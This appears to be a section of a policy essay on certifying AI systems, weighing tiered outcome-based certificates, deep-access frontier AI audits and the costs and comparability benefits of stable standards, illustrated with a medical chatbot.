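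### Certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to depend on what happens to people after a system is deployed. They worry that minimum standards become the most that companies aim for. Their proposed certificate has several levels, like the LEED ratings for green buildings. The lowest level would rely on evidence that responsible companies already have, such as safety tests and incident records. Each higher level would require stronger evidence of benefit, and the certifier would periodically raise the requirements as measurement improves.

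This is the most direct response to omission. A certifier who measures patients' health would detect the effect of delayed visits even if nobody had listed them. A company seeking the top level would also have a reason to look for such effects itself.

Measuring whether an AI system improves patients' health is also likely to be slow and expensive. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification is feasible because leading developers already run safety tests, keep monitoring logs and document their procedures. That is a good argument for the lowest level of certificate, but none of this material shows whether patients became healthier. Finding out might require following users and similar non-users for a year. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, and the certifier would have to decide whether evidence about the old version still applies.

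An outcome measure can be incomplete too. If the certificate is based only on patients' health, a developer may neglect their privacy. LEED also lets strong results on some criteria make up for weak ones on others, so it has the same risks as any weighted total.

### Auditing with deep access

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that rely less on a fixed list. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including model internals, training records and the minutes of safety decisions. They could choose their own metrics instead of checking only those the company prefers. The audits would also cover social effects such as addiction to AI.

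An auditor with this freedom doesn't have to wait for the next edition of a scorecard. If an auditor of the medical chatbot reads a sample of conversations and notices users saying they have cancelled appointments, the auditor can investigate at once and report the problem, even if no rule mentions it.

Each finding would also list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically if one of them stopped being true, since an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as company culture, conduct a review after a major release or incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

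Most of this does not yet exist. The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice and depends heavily on what the company chooses to provide. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

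Giving auditors deep access has drawbacks even where it is possible. Companies risk leaks of valuable secrets, there are few qualified auditors, and an auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. Auditors' judgements are also harder to compare than test results. If two auditors pursue different problems at two companies, a buyer can't easily tell which product is safer. The proposal includes accreditation, a body to oversee the auditors and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, all of which take time to set up.

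### The case for stable standards

All these proposals make certification less stable, and developers have good reasons to want stability. A developer may need a year or more to design a product, gather data and test it. IEC 61508 requires engineers to fix the level of safety before design begins, because the level determines what evidence they must collect. If the requirements change halfway through, some of that evidence may be useless. Autischer and colleagues describe the uncertainty in Europe, where companies know their general duties but not the specifications they will have to meet.

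Stable standards also make results comparable. A hospital choosing between a chatbot certified under last year's scorecard and one certified under this year's can't tell whether the newer certificate means a safer product unless it knows how the two editions differ. Papakonstantinou and colleagues put comparable results first among their requirements for a certificate, because buyers can reward a better product only if they can recognise it. But they also want the requirements to change regularly, which will make comparison harder each time.

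Frequent revision burdens small companies most, because much of the cost is the same for a business of any size. Suppose each new edition costs every developer £300,000 in tests, paperwork and expert advice. With annual revision, a company with revenue of £3 million would spend 10% of it, while one with revenue of £3 billion would spend 0.01%. Revising every three years would reduce the small company's average annual cost to about 3.3% of revenue. If annual revision drove small developers out of the market, the public could lose products that were safer than the ones that remained.

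These costs depend on what the regulator changes. A developer whose system handles a listed risk well needs no new design work when the regulator asks new questions about that risk. A new attribute may require new data, new expertise and a different product. A regulator could therefore replace questions often and add attributes less often, with long notice. However, urgent omissions would then take longer to fix, and developers might use the notice period to lobby against the change.

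The regulator can preserve comparability more easily, by testing a sample of systems on both the old and new editions and publishing both sets of results. If most systems do much worse on the new edition, buyers learn that the old certificates overstated how good the systems were. If the systems' ranking also changes, buyers learn that they were choosing the wrong products by relying on the old scorecard.
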